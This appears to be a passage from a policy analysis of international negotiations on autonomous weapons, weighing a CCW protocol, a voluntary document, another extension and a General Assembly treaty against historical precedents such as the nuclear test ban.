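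Some European governments have not committed to one position. According to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, Germany's foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus but did not rule out supporting a different mandate. Germany also considers the 2028 deadline important. Its stance on the mandate probably explains why press accounts put it in both camps. A government with that position can help draft a compromise but is unlikely to break with Washington to get a treaty.

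Supporters could try to force a negotiation inside the CCW. Human Rights Watch counted 70 supporting parties in September, enough to have a conference convened under Article 8, and Stop Killer Robots notes that such a conference would be open to every state. But the conference would still need consensus, and if supporters voted instead, objectors could deny that the result was a CCW protocol. The threat of a conference may be more useful than the conference itself, since it would show Russia that blocking one mandate does not stop supporters from seeking a negotiation.

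A voluntary document seems more likely than a binding protocol because it is close to what the United States already wants. If it had an annex on giving notice of patrols and exchanging records after an accident, it could reduce the danger at the disputed reef more than a binding protocol that covered only the lawfulness of attacks. But a government could stop giving notice during a crisis, when its rival needed it.

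Another extension is the most likely outcome because it requires the least from everyone. In December 2021 Germany's disarmament ambassador, Thomas Goebel, interpreted a new mandate as an instruction to agree on "concrete measures" in 2022, Anews reported. The experts did not agree on any that year. The 2026 mandate has a clearer task and a deadline, but missing the deadline has no automatic consequence.

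After the November conference, some observers and former officers urged states to prepare for a process outside the CCW, according to Infocom. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) argues for using the General Assembly, where every UN member can contribute. The United States would be hard to persuade, since it voted against even the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI.

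The Assembly has previously adopted treaties that were blocked in consensus forums. In 1996 India prevented the Conference on Disarmament from adopting a ban on nuclear test explosions, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. All five permanent members of the Security Council signed. The treaty has never entered into force, but all five stopped test explosions in the 1990s and did not resume them for decades. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a consensus conference, and the Assembly adopted it within a week.

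The test ban helped strategic stability because the main nuclear rivals had negotiated and wanted it, and the state that blocked it was outside their agreement. With autonomous weapons, the main rivals themselves object. The General Assembly could adopt a treaty despite their opposition, but it could not make them join.

Limits on one side would still help a little. In the exchange between two automated batteries, a cap on one was enough to end the firing. A European army bound by a strict treaty might therefore be less likely to prolong an accidental clash with Russia. But the withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that the states closest to Russia would be the least willing to accept such limits alone.

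Willing states could use both forums, negotiating strict rules on human control among themselves while they keep working in the CCW on notification and contact between rivals. To avoid repeating the failure of 2011, they would need to accept from the start that the CCW text will be weaker than their own treaty, and word both so that joining one does not excuse a state from its duties under the other.
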